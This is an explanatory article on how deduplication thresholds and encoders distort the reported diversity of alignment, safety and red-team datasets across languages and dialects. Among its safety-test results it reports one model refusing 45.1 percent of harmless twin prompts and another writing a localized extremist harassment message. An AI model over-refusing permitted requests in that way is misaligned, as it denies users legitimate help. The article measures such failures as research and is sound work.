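# How errors in automatic deduplication distort diversity figures for alignment datasets

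## How deduplication works and where diversity figures come from

Deduplication removes repeated items from a dataset. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. People who build alignment datasets use software to deduplicate them, because they collect or generate far more text than anyone could read and compare. The software produces a smaller dataset and a count of the items that remain. Some builders publish this count, under a name like "unique prompts", as evidence that the dataset is varied. The count depends on how the software decides whether two texts are the same.

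Take four invented prompts:

1. "My landlord is not giving back my deposit. What can I do?"
2. "My landlord ain't giving back my deposit. What can I do?"
3. "Mon propriétaire ne me rend pas ma caution. Que puis-je faire ?"
4. "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?"

A common deduplication method gives every pair of texts a similarity score and treats pairs above a chosen threshold as duplicates. Prompt 2 is a dialect rewrite of prompt 1, and prompt 3 is its French translation. Suppose prompts 1 and 2 score 0.95, the French prompt scores 0.80 against prompt 1 and 0.78 against prompt 2, and the knife question scores about 0.40 against every other prompt. These scores are made up, but Yang (2026) found a similar pattern in paired tweets in *The Dialect Tax*, where dialect versions scored 0.92 on average and translations scored between 0.534 and 0.872.

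| Threshold | Prompts treated as one | "Unique prompts" reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | none | 4 |
| 0.90 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 0.77 | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software merges the dialect rewrite with its original, keeps the translation as a separate prompt, and reports three unique prompts. Every row uses the same prompts. All three thresholds come from real projects or software described below.

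### The datasets

Each item in a preference dataset holds a prompt, an answer people chose and one they rejected, and developers train a model towards the chosen answers. Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, built ArabPref, a preference dataset on appropriate behaviour in the 22 countries of the Arab League. They give its size as 31,060 training pairs, with 15,530 in English and 15,530 in Modern Standard Arabic. They deduplicated the English text before translating it, so the total counts each translation as an additional pair.

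*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes red-team datasets as "structured collections of adversarial or high-risk prompts". Developers use them to find where a model fails, and most are in English. *Chain of Risk* (2026) pooled seven public red-team sources, dropped the non-English prompts and removed near-duplicates (texts that differ only in small changes of wording or format), which left about 43,000 prompts. Removing near-duplicates was meant to stop lightly modified copies of one attack from giving some sources too much weight. Because of the language filter, any diversity figure for that pool describes only English prompts.

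*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cleaned up an older evaluation dataset, a fixed set of factual questions for scoring finished models. In the older set, 119 questions asked for the founding dates of different Colombian municipalities. Filtering with a similarity threshold of 0.77 cut the set from 3,095 questions to 2,871, and a further pass based on word frequencies, with people reviewing the matches, cut it to 2,664.

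### Embeddings, cosine similarity and thresholds

The scores in the example compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model, the encoder, assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. EmbeddingGemma, the small Google encoder that Yang used, produces lists of up to 768 numbers. To compare two lists x and y, the software computes the cosine of the angle between them:

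cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. The denominator is the product of the lists' lengths, where the length ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Semantic Deduplication*, a page in the manual for NVIDIA's data-cleaning software, gives an example with the lists (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.96, 0.28, 0, 0). Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 1 × 0.96 = 0.96.

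A cosine of 1 means that two lists point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles. Encoders seldom use the whole range. Unrelated documents in Yang's test averaged 0.41, so a score of 0.80 does not mean that two texts are 80 percent the same. Encoders also spread their scores differently, so a threshold chosen for one may not work for another. *SimpleQA Verified* used its threshold of 0.77 with Google's Gemini embeddings. Liang and colleagues used a different encoder for ArabPref and chose 0.90 for the preference pairs after looking through matches at thresholds from 0.70 to 0.95.

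The threshold turns a continuous score into a yes-or-no decision, so of two texts with nearly the same score, one may be kept and the other removed. *CuraWeb* (2026), which deals with web text for the first stage of model training, criticises the usual fixed cut-off, such as 0.95, for discarding too much text near the line. Its own scheme discards a document only once it has enough penalty points from several matches scoring between 0.90 and 1.00. This makes the cut-off less abrupt, but someone still has to decide how many points are enough.

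### MinHash

Of the two standard procedures, MinHash is the older and looks only at wording. Andrei Broder published it in 1997, and Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, set out a version for language-model training data. The software begins by cutting each text into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of n words or characters. With runs of three words, prompt 1 becomes "my landlord is", "landlord is not", "is not giving" and so on, ten in all. Prompt 2 yields nine. The measure of overlap between two such sets A and B is the Jaccard index, the number of n-grams they share divided by the number of different n-grams in the two together:

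J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Prompts 1 and 2 share six 3-grams out of thirteen, which gives 0.46. The French prompt shares none with either and scores 0.

Working this out for every pair in a large dataset would take too long, so MinHash estimates it. A hash function gives each n-gram what is in effect a random number, and the software notes the smallest number in each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard index. Repeating this with many hash functions produces a signature for each text, and texts with similar sets of n-grams get similar signatures. In the version of Lee and colleagues a signature has 9,000 values, in 450 bands of 20. Two texts become a candidate pair if all 20 values agree in at least one band, and for texts with Jaccard index s the probability of that is

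1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The formula gives about 2 percent for s = 0.6, 30 percent for s = 0.7 and 99 percent for s = 0.8, so it acts as an approximate threshold. A slower check then counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, and confirms the match only if the texts are more than 80 percent alike on that measure. Counted in words, prompts 1 and 2 would pass this check at 0.83, but with a Jaccard index of 0.46 they almost never become candidates. MinHash with these settings reports four unique prompts.

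That result depends a lot on text length. Changing one word in the middle of a 200-word document leaves the Jaccard index on 3-grams at 0.97, while a change of about the same size in a prompt of a dozen words more than halves it. Lee and colleagues worked mostly with web pages and news articles, so their settings may not suit prompts. Settings for alignment data also vary widely. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing such data, compares runs of three characters, with a default threshold of 0.85. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) used runs of nine characters and a threshold of 0.5 on Reddit stories with their upvotes, and cut an early version of that corpus from 87,000 items to 50,000.

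The number of unique items also depends on which fields are compared. *CuratorKIT* finds exact copies among preference pairs by comparing the prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer together. A prompt that occurs with three different rejected answers stays in the dataset three times, so the number of unique items can exceed the number of unique prompts.

In the last step, the software links every matching pair and treats each connected set of texts as one group. If text A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in the same group, even if A and C have little in common. The largest group Lee and colleagues found this way in C4, a large collection of web pages, had 250,933 texts.

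### SemDeDup

Wording-based methods cannot find a semantic duplicate, a text with the same content in different words or another language. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, proposed comparing embeddings instead, and their procedure is still in use:

1. An encoder produces an embedding for every text.
2. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into k groups. It starts with k centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre (the centroid) to the average of its members, and repeats until the centres settle.
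3. Within each group, the software computes the cosine similarity of every pair.
4. It treats pairs that score above 1 − ε as duplicates, where ε is a small number that the builder picks.
5. From each set of duplicates it keeps the text with the lowest similarity to the centroid, and deletes the others.

The rule in step 5 keeps the least typical copy in each group. Abbas and colleagues compared this rule with keeping a random copy or the most typical copy on image data. The resulting models reached 66.90, 66.90 and 66.73 percent accuracy respectively on a standard image test, so the choice of rule hardly affected accuracy. It can matter a good deal for coverage, the range of requests, topics and language varieties in a dataset, because it determines which version of a request survives. If most prompts in a group are in standard English, the centroid will tend to lie near standard English,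 and the dialect version of the landlord question will probably stay. If most are in dialect, the standard English version will probably stay. The count is the same in both cases. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) lists a variant called FairDeDup that changes the rule to protect under-represented groups.

The five steps don't show that the code can delete a text without leaving a similar one in the dataset. Within each group, the code ranks the texts from least to most typical and deletes any text that is too similar to one ranked above it. NVIDIA notes in its manual that the higher-ranked text counts even if the software deletes that one as well. For example, suppose three embeddings lie in a plane at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, ranked in that order, and the similarity threshold is 0.90. The code deletes the second because its similarity to the first is 0.94. It also deletes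 the third, whose similarity to the second is 0.94, although the third's similarity to the only remaining text is 0.77.

The grouping in step 2 reduces the number of calculations. For the 440 million images that Abbas and colleagues cleaned, comparing all pairs would have taken about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ calculations, while comparing only within 50,000 groups took about 4.6 × 10¹². But the software never compares two texts from different groups, however similar they are. The French landlord question may well end up in a group of other French prompts. In that case, the software keeps it even at a threshold of 0.77, and the count in the bottom row of the table is 3 instead of 2.

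Abbas and colleagues estimated that this method caught 94.6 percent of duplicates when they kept 63 percent of the images, and 89.0 percent when they kept 40 percent. They estimated the true number of duplicates from a sample of groups and the 20 nearest neighbours of each, so they did not count any that lay farther away. More importantly, these figures are averages over images. If an encoder places French and English in separate regions, the method would mainly miss duplicates that are translations, and an average over images could not reveal this. Other pipelines restrict comparison in a similar way without k-means. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a safety evaluation set, compares the wording of prompts only within the same harm domain and type of task.

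NVIDIA's software runs the same procedure with EmbeddingGemma as its default encoder. The default ε is 0.01 (a threshold of 0.99), but the quick-start example on the same page sets ε to 0.07 (a threshold of 0.93). A builder who copies the example merges the first two landlord prompts, which the default would keep separate. Abbas and colleagues adjusted ε until the dataset had the size they wanted. That is reasonable when the aim is cheaper training, but because they chose how many items to keep, that number can't be reported as a finding about how varied the data were.

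Many dataset builders run both procedures, comparing wording first because that takes little compute. ArabPref went through MinHash and then an embedding comparison. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) did the same with web text about manufacturing, using 1,000 groups and an ε of 0.15, and the two steps together removed about 80 percent of the documents.

### How little wording true duplicates can share

Measuring how often a detector is wrong requires texts in which people have already identified the duplicates. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, by Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, introduces such a dataset, NEWS-COPY, drawn from old American newspapers. Local papers cut stories from the same news agencies to fit the page and usually printed them within a day or so of each other, which kept the search small enough to do by hand. The dataset has 27,210 articles and 122,876 duplicate pairs. Two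 articles count as duplicates if they come from the same original story, however much editors cut them or scanning software garbled them.

Duplicates in the test portion had an average Jaccard index of 0.30 on 3-grams. In 19 percent of the pairs, the two articles shared no run of ten words. A word-overlap threshold high enough to keep different stories apart will miss many pairs like these.

Silcock and colleagues scored each method by how well its groups agreed with the human ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. MinHash scored 73.7. An encoder trained on labelled examples of duplicates and non-duplicates scored 91.5, but the same kind of encoder without that training scored only 70. Zhang, Vallis and colleagues (2023) later repeated the test in *RETSim* and got 78.3 for a better-tuned MinHash and between 73 and 74.2 for two general multilingual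 encoders. The embeddings' advantage therefore came from training the encoder on what counts as a duplicate. The alignment projects described above used off-the-shelf general encoders. NEWS-COPY consists of English newspaper text full of scanning errors, so these results don't show how well such encoders work on short prompts, but they give no reason to trust an encoder merely because it compares meanings.

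The choice of method also changed the counts. On ten million newspaper articles, the trained encoder found 810,080 stories that appeared more than once, with an average of 6.41 copies each. MinHash found 486,460, with an average of 11.55 copies each. The average in the hand-labelled data was 6.3, so MinHash had probably lumped many different stories together while missing others.

### What builders do with the result, and the two ways it goes wrong

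Builders use a detector's output to remove items, as in the cases above, to check for contamination (the presence of test items or their equivalents in training data), and to claim diversity. *STELLAR-E* (2026), a system that generates evaluation questions, discards any question whose embedding is too close to another in its group, and states that this "ensures the final dataset contains maximally diverse examples". *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset of prompts for image generators, removes pairs that score above 0.8 and describes the remainder as 5,555,147 "diverse prompts".

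Neither statement follows from the procedure. Deleting close neighbours guarantees at most a minimum distance between the items that the software compared. It cannot add missing topics or languages, and five million well-spaced prompts could all be about the same few subjects. Some formulas are meant to measure the spread itself, but they also rely on embeddings, usually of a set that has already been deduplicated.

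A detector can make two kinds of error. A false merge treats two texts as one when they should count separately. A missed duplicate treats two texts as separate when they should count as one. What each error does depends on the use:

| Use | False merge | Missed duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Removing items | deletes a text that was needed | leaves a repeat in place |
| Checking contamination | flags a clean test item | lets a leaked test item pass |
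| Claiming diversity | makes the count too low | makes the count too high |

Both errors occur with both procedures. Silcock and colleagues ran their trained encoder and MinHash on a collection of online news and read samples of the groups that only one of them found. False merges made up 44 percent of the groups found only by MinHash and 20 percent of those found only by the encoder, where they often joined an article and its later update. In a contamination check on the same collection, the encoder flagged 903 articles in the held-out portion as also occurring in the training portion, and MinHash flagged 88. Judging by a sample, about 16 percent of the encoder's matches were wrong, so MinHash still missed several hundred duplicates.

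Whether a merge is an error depends on what the dataset's builder meant to count. Suppose the dataset with the landlord question is meant to represent speakers of different kinds of English, so the dialect version counts separately but translations count as repeats. The correct total is then three: the standard prompt, the dialect prompt and the knife question. At a threshold of 0.90, the software also reports three, but only because two errors cancel out. It deleted one of the two English versions (a false merge) and kept the French one (a missed duplicate).

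## Deciding which items should count as duplicates

The correct total in the landlord example depended on the builder's purpose, and one dataset often serves several purposes.

The table below compares six possible items with the English prompt "My landlord is not giving back my deposit. What can I do?" The count of requests is the number of different things people ask for in the whole dataset. Language coverage is the number of different requests in each language variety (a language or dialect), so a request that appears in two varieties counts once in each. A localized version is a translation that also swaps in names, institutions or events from the place where people speak the language.

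| Item | Contamination check | Count of requests | Language coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | duplicate | duplicate | duplicate |
| Paraphrase: "How do I get my deposit back from my landlord?" | duplicate | duplicate | duplicate |
| Translation into French | duplicate | duplicate | separate |
| Dialect rewrite with "ain't" | duplicate | duplicate | separate if the builder wants to cover the dialect |
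| Localized version: a French prompt that asks about a French tenancy law | duplicate if the same answer fits both | separate if the local detail changes the answer | separate |
| Opposite request: "My tenant wants the deposit back. How can I keep it?" | separate | separate | separate |

The contamination column depends on whether seeing the item in training would help a model with the test item, and a translation can help a lot. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four open models on English practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, along with Arabic translations of the test questions, and then tested the models in English. With all the translated questions in the training data, Mistral's accuracy rose from 57.7 to 69.0 percent and Llama's from 33.2 to 43.1 percent. Gemma gained 6.4 points and Qwen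 2.8.

Some of this gain may come from practice with the format. No model in the comparison trained on Arabic translations of other questions, and Gemma started at 22.0 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Results were mixed on a second test, XQuAD, where remembering the question helps less because a supplied passage contains the answer. Still, all four models improved on MMLU, which is reason enough to treat a translated test question as a duplicate in a contamination check.

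### The case for merging translations and dialect rewrites

Translating a prompt does not add a new request to a dataset. If someone translates a thousand prompts into 43 other languages, the dataset grows to 44,000 prompts but still contains only the thousand requests chosen by whoever wrote the originals.

The larger part of MSAFETEMP, a safety dataset from Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag's *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), contains 1,841,915 prompts in 44 languages, all made from 2,500 harmful English prompts, or about 737 for each original. A language model first replaces the words that make a prompt harmful with labelled gaps. It then translates the resulting template, writes two paraphrases of it in each language, and fills the gaps in each of the three templates with up to five sets of harmful words. Putting harmless words in the same gaps produces harmless counterparts, and using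 names from a list of local groups, events and institutions produces localized versions.

Neuwinger and colleagues don't treat the 1.8 million prompts as independent. They keep everything made from one original together in either the training or the test data, and they calculate confidence intervals by resampling originals.

This makes a large difference. They held out 500 originals for testing, and an AI judge found that the open model Olmo-3.1-32B gave unsafe answers to 10.7 percent of the roughly 300,000 translated prompts made from them. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 9.4 to 12.1. If the prompts were independent, it would extend only about 0.1 points either side. An interval of the actual width implies a standard error of about 0.69 points, which is what a much smaller number of independent prompts would give:

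0.107 × 0.893 / 0.0069² ≈ 2,000

By this rough calculation, the translated prompts provide more information about Olmo's overall rate than 500 prompts would, but less than 1 percent as much as their number suggests.

Training results also support merging translations. Training on MSAFETEMP made models safer in languages missing from the training data, by nearly as much as in the languages it included. A training set may therefore not need every request in every language.

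### The case against merging them

Models can respond differently to the same request in another language, and a test that keeps only one version will miss this. The table gives the percentage of prompts that drew an unsafe answer in the test on the 500 held-out originals. The English versions went through the same process as the others, except for translation.

| Model | English versions | Translated versions | Localized versions |
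|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 4.3 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 4.1 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Apertus looks much safer than Llama in English, but the order reverses in translation. Averages over languages also hide differences between them. Llama's rate on translated prompts was 0.6 percent in Hungarian and 14.1 percent in Japanese. Language hardly mattered for Qwen, so the value of keeping translations depends on the model, and a dataset builder can't know which models people will test later.

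The evidence on dialects is weaker. *SalamahBench* (2026) pairs safety prompts in Modern Standard Arabic with dialect versions, and found that safety varied with the model, the kind of harm and the variety of Arabic. In *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), seven models gave unsafe answers to only 0.20 to 4.60 percent of 500 harmful dialect prompts. These low rates make a large dialect effect unlikely in those models, but the study used only dialect prompts, and its AI judge agreed with a human annotator on 77.7 percent of a sample. The closest thing to a dialect pair in MSAFETEMP is German and Swiss German, whose rates differed by at most 2.1 points across the eight models tested on the held-out originals.

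Using model behaviour to decide what counts as a new request is a problem because paraphrases change behaviour too. In the same test, Apertus-70B gave unsafe answers to 11.7 percent of prompts from the main templates and 15.4 percent of prompts from the paraphrased ones. All seven models did worse on the paraphrases, though they did not on a second set of shorter, more direct requests. If every version that changes a model's answer were a new request, rewording alone could raise the count without limit.

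Different behaviour is a good reason to keep a version in a test, but it doesn't make the version a new request. The larger part of MSAFETEMP can fairly be described as having 2,500 original requests and 44 languages, with a separate count for each language. An audit by language slice (the part of a dataset in one variety) would need those separate counts anyway. Each record includes an identifier for its original, so anyone can work out these counts without a similarity score, but prompts collected from users have no such identifier.

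### Localized versions and opposite requests

One English original in MSAFETEMP asks for a message encouraging students to join in bullying a classmate. A German version with generic fills asks for a message urging football fans to harass a referee. The localized German version asks for a message urging the Identitarian Movement, which German and Austrian security services classify as right-wing extremist, to harass naturalised citizens, and it uses a far-right term of abuse for those citizens. Olmo-3-7B refused all five generic versions but wrote the localized message.

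These prompts share a template but request different things. Even the referee version changes both the language and the target, who is no longer a classmate. Merging all of these prompts would therefore produce a count of templates rather than requests.

To test whether local names matter on their own, Neuwinger and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed only the fills, in twelve languages. Apertus-8B gave unsafe answers to 11.2 percent of prompts with generic fills and 13.1 percent with local ones. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the figures were 14.0 and 13.3 percent. The rates were close, but the two kinds of fill often caused failures on different requests. Of the requests that drew an unsafe answer from a model with at least one kind of fill, only 40 to 45 percent did so with both. Of those that failed with just one kind, about 45 percent failed only with local names, and a test made only of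 translations would have missed them.

But a second set of generic names might have found just as many new failures. When Apertus-70B saw only the first fill of each translated template, 14.4 percent of the templates produced an unsafe answer, compared with 25.8 percent when it saw all the fills, up to five per template. The results therefore support testing each request with several names, but they don't show that local names find more failures than other names. The better argument for counting localized versions separately is that they concern different people and institutions. They are also scarce. Only 28 percent of the templates had a gap that a local name fitted, and localized prompts make up about 5 percent of the larger part.

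Opposite requests, such as a harmful prompt and its harmless twin, need to stay separate for every use. In the test on held-out originals, GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to at most 0.5 percent of the harmful prompts in any group, but it also refused 45.1 percent of the harmless twins. Merging each twin with its harmful partner would hide these refusals. However, some twins are less harmless than their label. Native or fluent speakers with safety expertise agreed with only 65 percent of the harmless labels they checked, and they often disagreed because a softened or fictional version still read as harmful. The true rate of mistaken refusals may therefore be lower than 45.1 percent.

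### Prompts, pairs and judgments

With preference data, the builder also has to choose which part of an item to count. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, built a dataset for aligning models with Islamic ethical and legal traditions. Experts compared answers from three models side by side and marked the unacceptable ones. Each unacceptable answer then formed a pair with an answer that the experts had written or approved. Most prompts have two or three rejected answers, so the totals differ widely:

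| What is counted | Total |
|---|---|
| Preference samples (prompt, accepted answer, rejected answer) | 5,386 |
| Different rejected answers | 5,329 |
| Different accepted answers | 2,357 |
| Different prompts | 2,243 |

There are 2.40 samples per prompt on average. Deduplication by prompt would keep 2,243 samples and delete 3,143, or 58 percent. It would remove few accepted answers, since 2,145 of the prompts have only one accepted answer. Nearly all the deleted samples would be rejected answers, which give a model different examples of what to avoid for the same question.

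It is unclear how much that loss would matter in training. Expert judges preferred the model trained with these preference samples in 28.0 percent of comparisons and the model trained without them in 20.9 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sencar and colleagues did not train a model on one sample per prompt.

Even 2,243 may overstate the number of different questions. In the larger pool these prompts came from, one of the three expert teams had often asked the same question in several forms. The experts had reason to vary the wording, since models could reason quite differently about the same issue when the phrasing changed. The team leads also wrote 150 new prompts to test the trained models. Six of those closely rephrased a training prompt, so they count as duplicates in a contamination check.

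Datasets also differ in how they count translations. Every sample in this dataset exists in both Arabic and English but is counted once in the total of 5,386. ArabPref counts each language version separately, and by that convention the total would be 10,772.

### Diversity that prompts do not show

Some preference datasets get most of their variety from the answers and the people who judge them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators chose among four answers to each prompt.

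Before collecting the data, the researchers tested how varied models' answers usually are. They sampled four answers from each of a range of models to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. On average, only 15 percent of these sets of four included an answer that leaned towards traditional values, such as religion and family ties. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", the share rose to 60 percent. The everyday prompts were the same both times, so any diversity measure computed from their embeddings would also be the same.

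The change affected what models could learn. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to favour traditional values, using one fixed set of prompts. An AI judge then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. The trained model gave the more traditional answer 49 percent of the time, no better than chance, after training on ordinary sampled answers, and 81 percent of the time after training on the deliberately varied ones. The same judge had picked the preferred answers for training, so the result shows what a model could learn from the data rather than how well it matched real people.

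Embeddings of the answers might capture this kind of variety, but no text embedding can capture disagreement between annotators. If two people see the same prompt and the same four answers and choose differently, only the recorded choice differs. In Community Alignment, 2,582 prompts have judgments from at least ten people each. Deduplicating by prompt would reduce those judgments from at least 25,820 to 2,582. Keeping one judgment per country would not solve this, because a survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries found that preferences varied widely within each country but little between countries.

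Merging translations would lose information here too. Professionals translated 1,146 of the English prompts into the other languages, and models don't always give equivalent answers across languages. When a Llama model was asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, its English answer was about civic engagement and inclusivity, while its Hindi answer was about free access, neutrality and saving time.

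Some dataset builders want a single judgment per item and treat disagreement as noise. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five judgments per item on a scale from −3 to 3, kept the three that agreed best, and averaged them. If those three differed by more than two points, the item was dropped. This suits a dataset meant to train a model on one shared standard of quality. But the 40,476 remaining samples are a poor measure of how much people disagree, and the high agreement between annotators, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, is partly a result of the filtering.

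## Testing the detector on languages and dialects and setting its threshold

Once builders have decided which items should count as duplicates, they can check whether the detector's scores match their decisions by testing it on pairs of texts whose relation they already know, such as prompts and their translations. They need such pairs in every language variety the dataset contains, as well as pairs of unrelated texts to provide a baseline score.

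### Dialects and translations in EmbeddingGemma

Yang ran a test of this kind on EmbeddingGemma, the default encoder in NVIDIA's deduplication software, using two collections of paired English texts. In one, a rule-based program had turned standard American English into five dialects: African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. In the other, people had rewritten tweets from African American English into standard English. For comparison, Yang used Google Translate to translate the standard versions into French, Chinese, Hindi, Polish, Khmer and Yoruba. Yang also made randomly damaged copies of the standard versions, for example by replacing 5 percent of the characters.

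The table gives each average score and shows how a pair with exactly that score would be classified at three thresholds. All the figures except those in the first and last rows come from the tweets.

| Compared with the standard English text | Average score | At 0.80 | At 0.90 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-generated dialect version | above 0.98 | merged | merged | merged |
| Copy with 5 percent of characters replaced | 0.956 | merged | merged | merged |
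| Original tweet in African American English | 0.92 | merged | merged | separate |
| Translation, closest of the six languages | 0.872 | merged | separate | separate |
| Copy with 15 percent of characters deleted | 0.840 | merged | separate | separate |
| Copy with random or alternating capitals | 0.702 to 0.786 | separate | separate | separate |
| Translation, most distant of the six languages | 0.534 | separate | separate | separate |
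| Unrelated document | 0.41 | separate | separate | separate |

For a count of requests, the detector should merge the pairs in every row but the last. That requires a threshold below 0.534, which is uncomfortably close to the average for unrelated documents. For a count that includes dialects, it should keep the tweet in African American English separate but merge the copy with random errors. A threshold of 0.95 falls between the averages for these two cases, but they are only 0.036 apart and individual pairs vary, so some would fall on the wrong side. The quick-start setting in NVIDIA's manual, 0.93, is almost exactly the average for the dialect tweets, so it would probably merge many of these pairs and keep many others separate.

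Random capitals lower the score more than translation into the closest language does. Software can avoid this error by converting all text to lower case before computing the embeddings.

Program-generated dialect text seems to be too easy a test. African American English scored above 0.98 when rules produced it but 0.92 in real tweets. Some of that gap may come from the kind of text, since the rules were applied to sentences from a question-answering dataset, not to tweets. Still, a builder who tested only on generated dialect would expect a threshold of 0.95 to merge nearly all dialect versions, but it would not do so for real tweets.

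These figures are for one encoder and one way of preparing the text. Yang began every text with a short instruction to make EmbeddingGemma produce embeddings for comparing sentences, as its makers recommend. A pipeline without this instruction may get different scores.

A dialect version of a test problem also isn't redundant just because it is very similar to the standard English version. Yang gave nine open language models reasoning problems in standard English and in altered versions. Accuracy fell by 3.09 points on the African American English versions, compared with 0.04 to 1.23 points on translations and randomly damaged text. So in an evaluation dataset, a threshold of 0.90 would tend to remove the versions that reduce accuracy most and keep translations that reduce it less.

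### Other encoders and other dialects

Yang's six translation languages together span a range of more than 0.3, and changing the encoder can matter as much as changing the language. The developers of a content filter described in *LionGuard 2* (2025) took English sentences from a safety benchmark, had a language model translate them, and averaged the similarity between each sentence and its translation. The results for four of their encoders were:

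| Encoder | English–Malay | English–Tamil | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| arctic-embed-l-v2.0 | 0.849 | 0.739 | 0.759 |
| embed-multilingual-v3.0 | 0.809 | 0.696 | 0.740 |
| bge-m3 | 0.797 | 0.641 | 0.692 |
| embed-v4.0 | 0.645 | 0.351 | 0.661 |

This text is closer to a red-team dataset than tweets are. At a threshold of 0.90, none of the four encoders would merge an average translation in any of the three languages. At 0.80, two would merge the average Malay translation, but none would merge the average Tamil or Chinese one. A count of "unique prompts" in a dataset in these four languages would include most requests several times, and Tamil versions would be counted as separate prompts more often than Malay ones.

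The lowest figure, 0.351 for Tamil in embed-v4.0, is below what unrelated documents score in EmbeddingGemma. embed-v4.0 may still be able to recognise Tamil translations, because its unrelated pairs might score even lower, but the developers did not report those scores. A general reputation for quality is also not enough to choose an encoder. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large gave the best results when the developers used it to classify harmful text, yet it placed Malay and Tamil further from English than two of its competitors did.

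For dialects of languages other than English, Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, measured the similarity between standard and dialect versions of the same sentences inside Llama-2-7B. The German and Italian sentences are short requests to a digital assistant, such as the South Tyrolean "stell an Wecker af 10 in der friah" (set an alarm for 10 in the morning). The average similarity was 0.783 for three German dialects, 0.858 for Neapolitan and 0.989 for Arabic dialects.

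If a sentence encoder behaved the same way, a threshold of 0.80 would merge most Arabic dialect versions with standard Arabic but keep many German dialect versions separate from standard German. The German part of a dataset would then appear more varied than the Arabic part, even if both contained the same requests in the same number of dialects.

However, the Arabic figure may be unreliable. Three of the varieties in the collection the sentences came from reportedly overlap heavily with Modern Standard Arabic, so some of the "dialect" sentences may be near-copies of standard ones. Llama-2 also splits both standard and dialectal Arabic into pieces of about 1.1 characters. With pieces that small, any two Arabic sentences might look alike to the model, and Srivastava and Chiang did not report a score for unrelated Arabic sentences.

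### Why unrelated texts can score high

If an encoder places all its embeddings in a narrow cone, even unrelated texts will be at a small angle to each other and get a high score. A simplified case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a part that all texts share, with length a, and a part of its own, with length b, and that all these parts are at right angles to one another. The similarity of two unrelated texts is then

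a² / (a² + b²)

Unrelated texts score 0.50 if the shared part is as long as the other part, and 0.80 if it is twice as long. In the second case, a threshold of 0.77 would merge the entire dataset.

There is some evidence that this crowding is worse in languages with little training data. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) passed sentences in 30 languages through nine language models. For each language, they picked 1,000 random pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) and averaged the cosine similarity between the models' internal states for the two tokens in each pair. They compared these averages with the amount of web text available in each language, from English and Spanish down to Lingala and Wolof.

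In most models and layers, the less text a language had, the more similar its random tokens were. In the final layer, the rank correlation between amount of text and token similarity was between −0.88 and −0.95 for three Llama models (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering), between −0.58 and −0.74 for three Qwen models, and between −0.25 and −0.42 for three Gemma models.

This is a reason to suspect that a fixed threshold causes more false merges in Wolof than in English, but Meyer and Buys didn't measure that error. They looked at single tokens inside language models, while a detector uses one embedding for a whole text. Developers also usually train sentence encoders further to push unrelated texts apart, which may undo some of the crowding. EmbeddingGemma comes from the Gemma family, where the pattern was weakest and even reversed in some earlier layers. Script probably matters as well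 as the amount of data, since Amharic, the only one of the 30 languages not written in the Latin alphabet, didn't fit the pattern. The study therefore gives little guidance on how languages in other scripts, such as Hindi or Thai, would behave.

Builders can check their own encoder directly with a set of sentences that exists in both languages. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026), a study of African languages, does this with a measure called the cosine gap:

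cosine gap = average similarity of true translations − average similarity of all pairs

With the 1,012 parallel sentences used there, the first average covers 1,012 translations and the second covers all 1,024,144 pairings of a sentence in one language with a sentence in the other. A large gap means that translations score well above the average pair. An encoder that averages 0.85 on translations and 0.75 on all pairs has a gap of only 0.10, so it may be worse at finding translations than one that averages 0.60 and 0.10.

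### Rescaling each language pair

The same two averages can put scores from different language pairs on a more comparable scale. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, needed such a scale to compare the written reasoning of six language models across seven languages. For each pair of languages, they rescaled the score as follows:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

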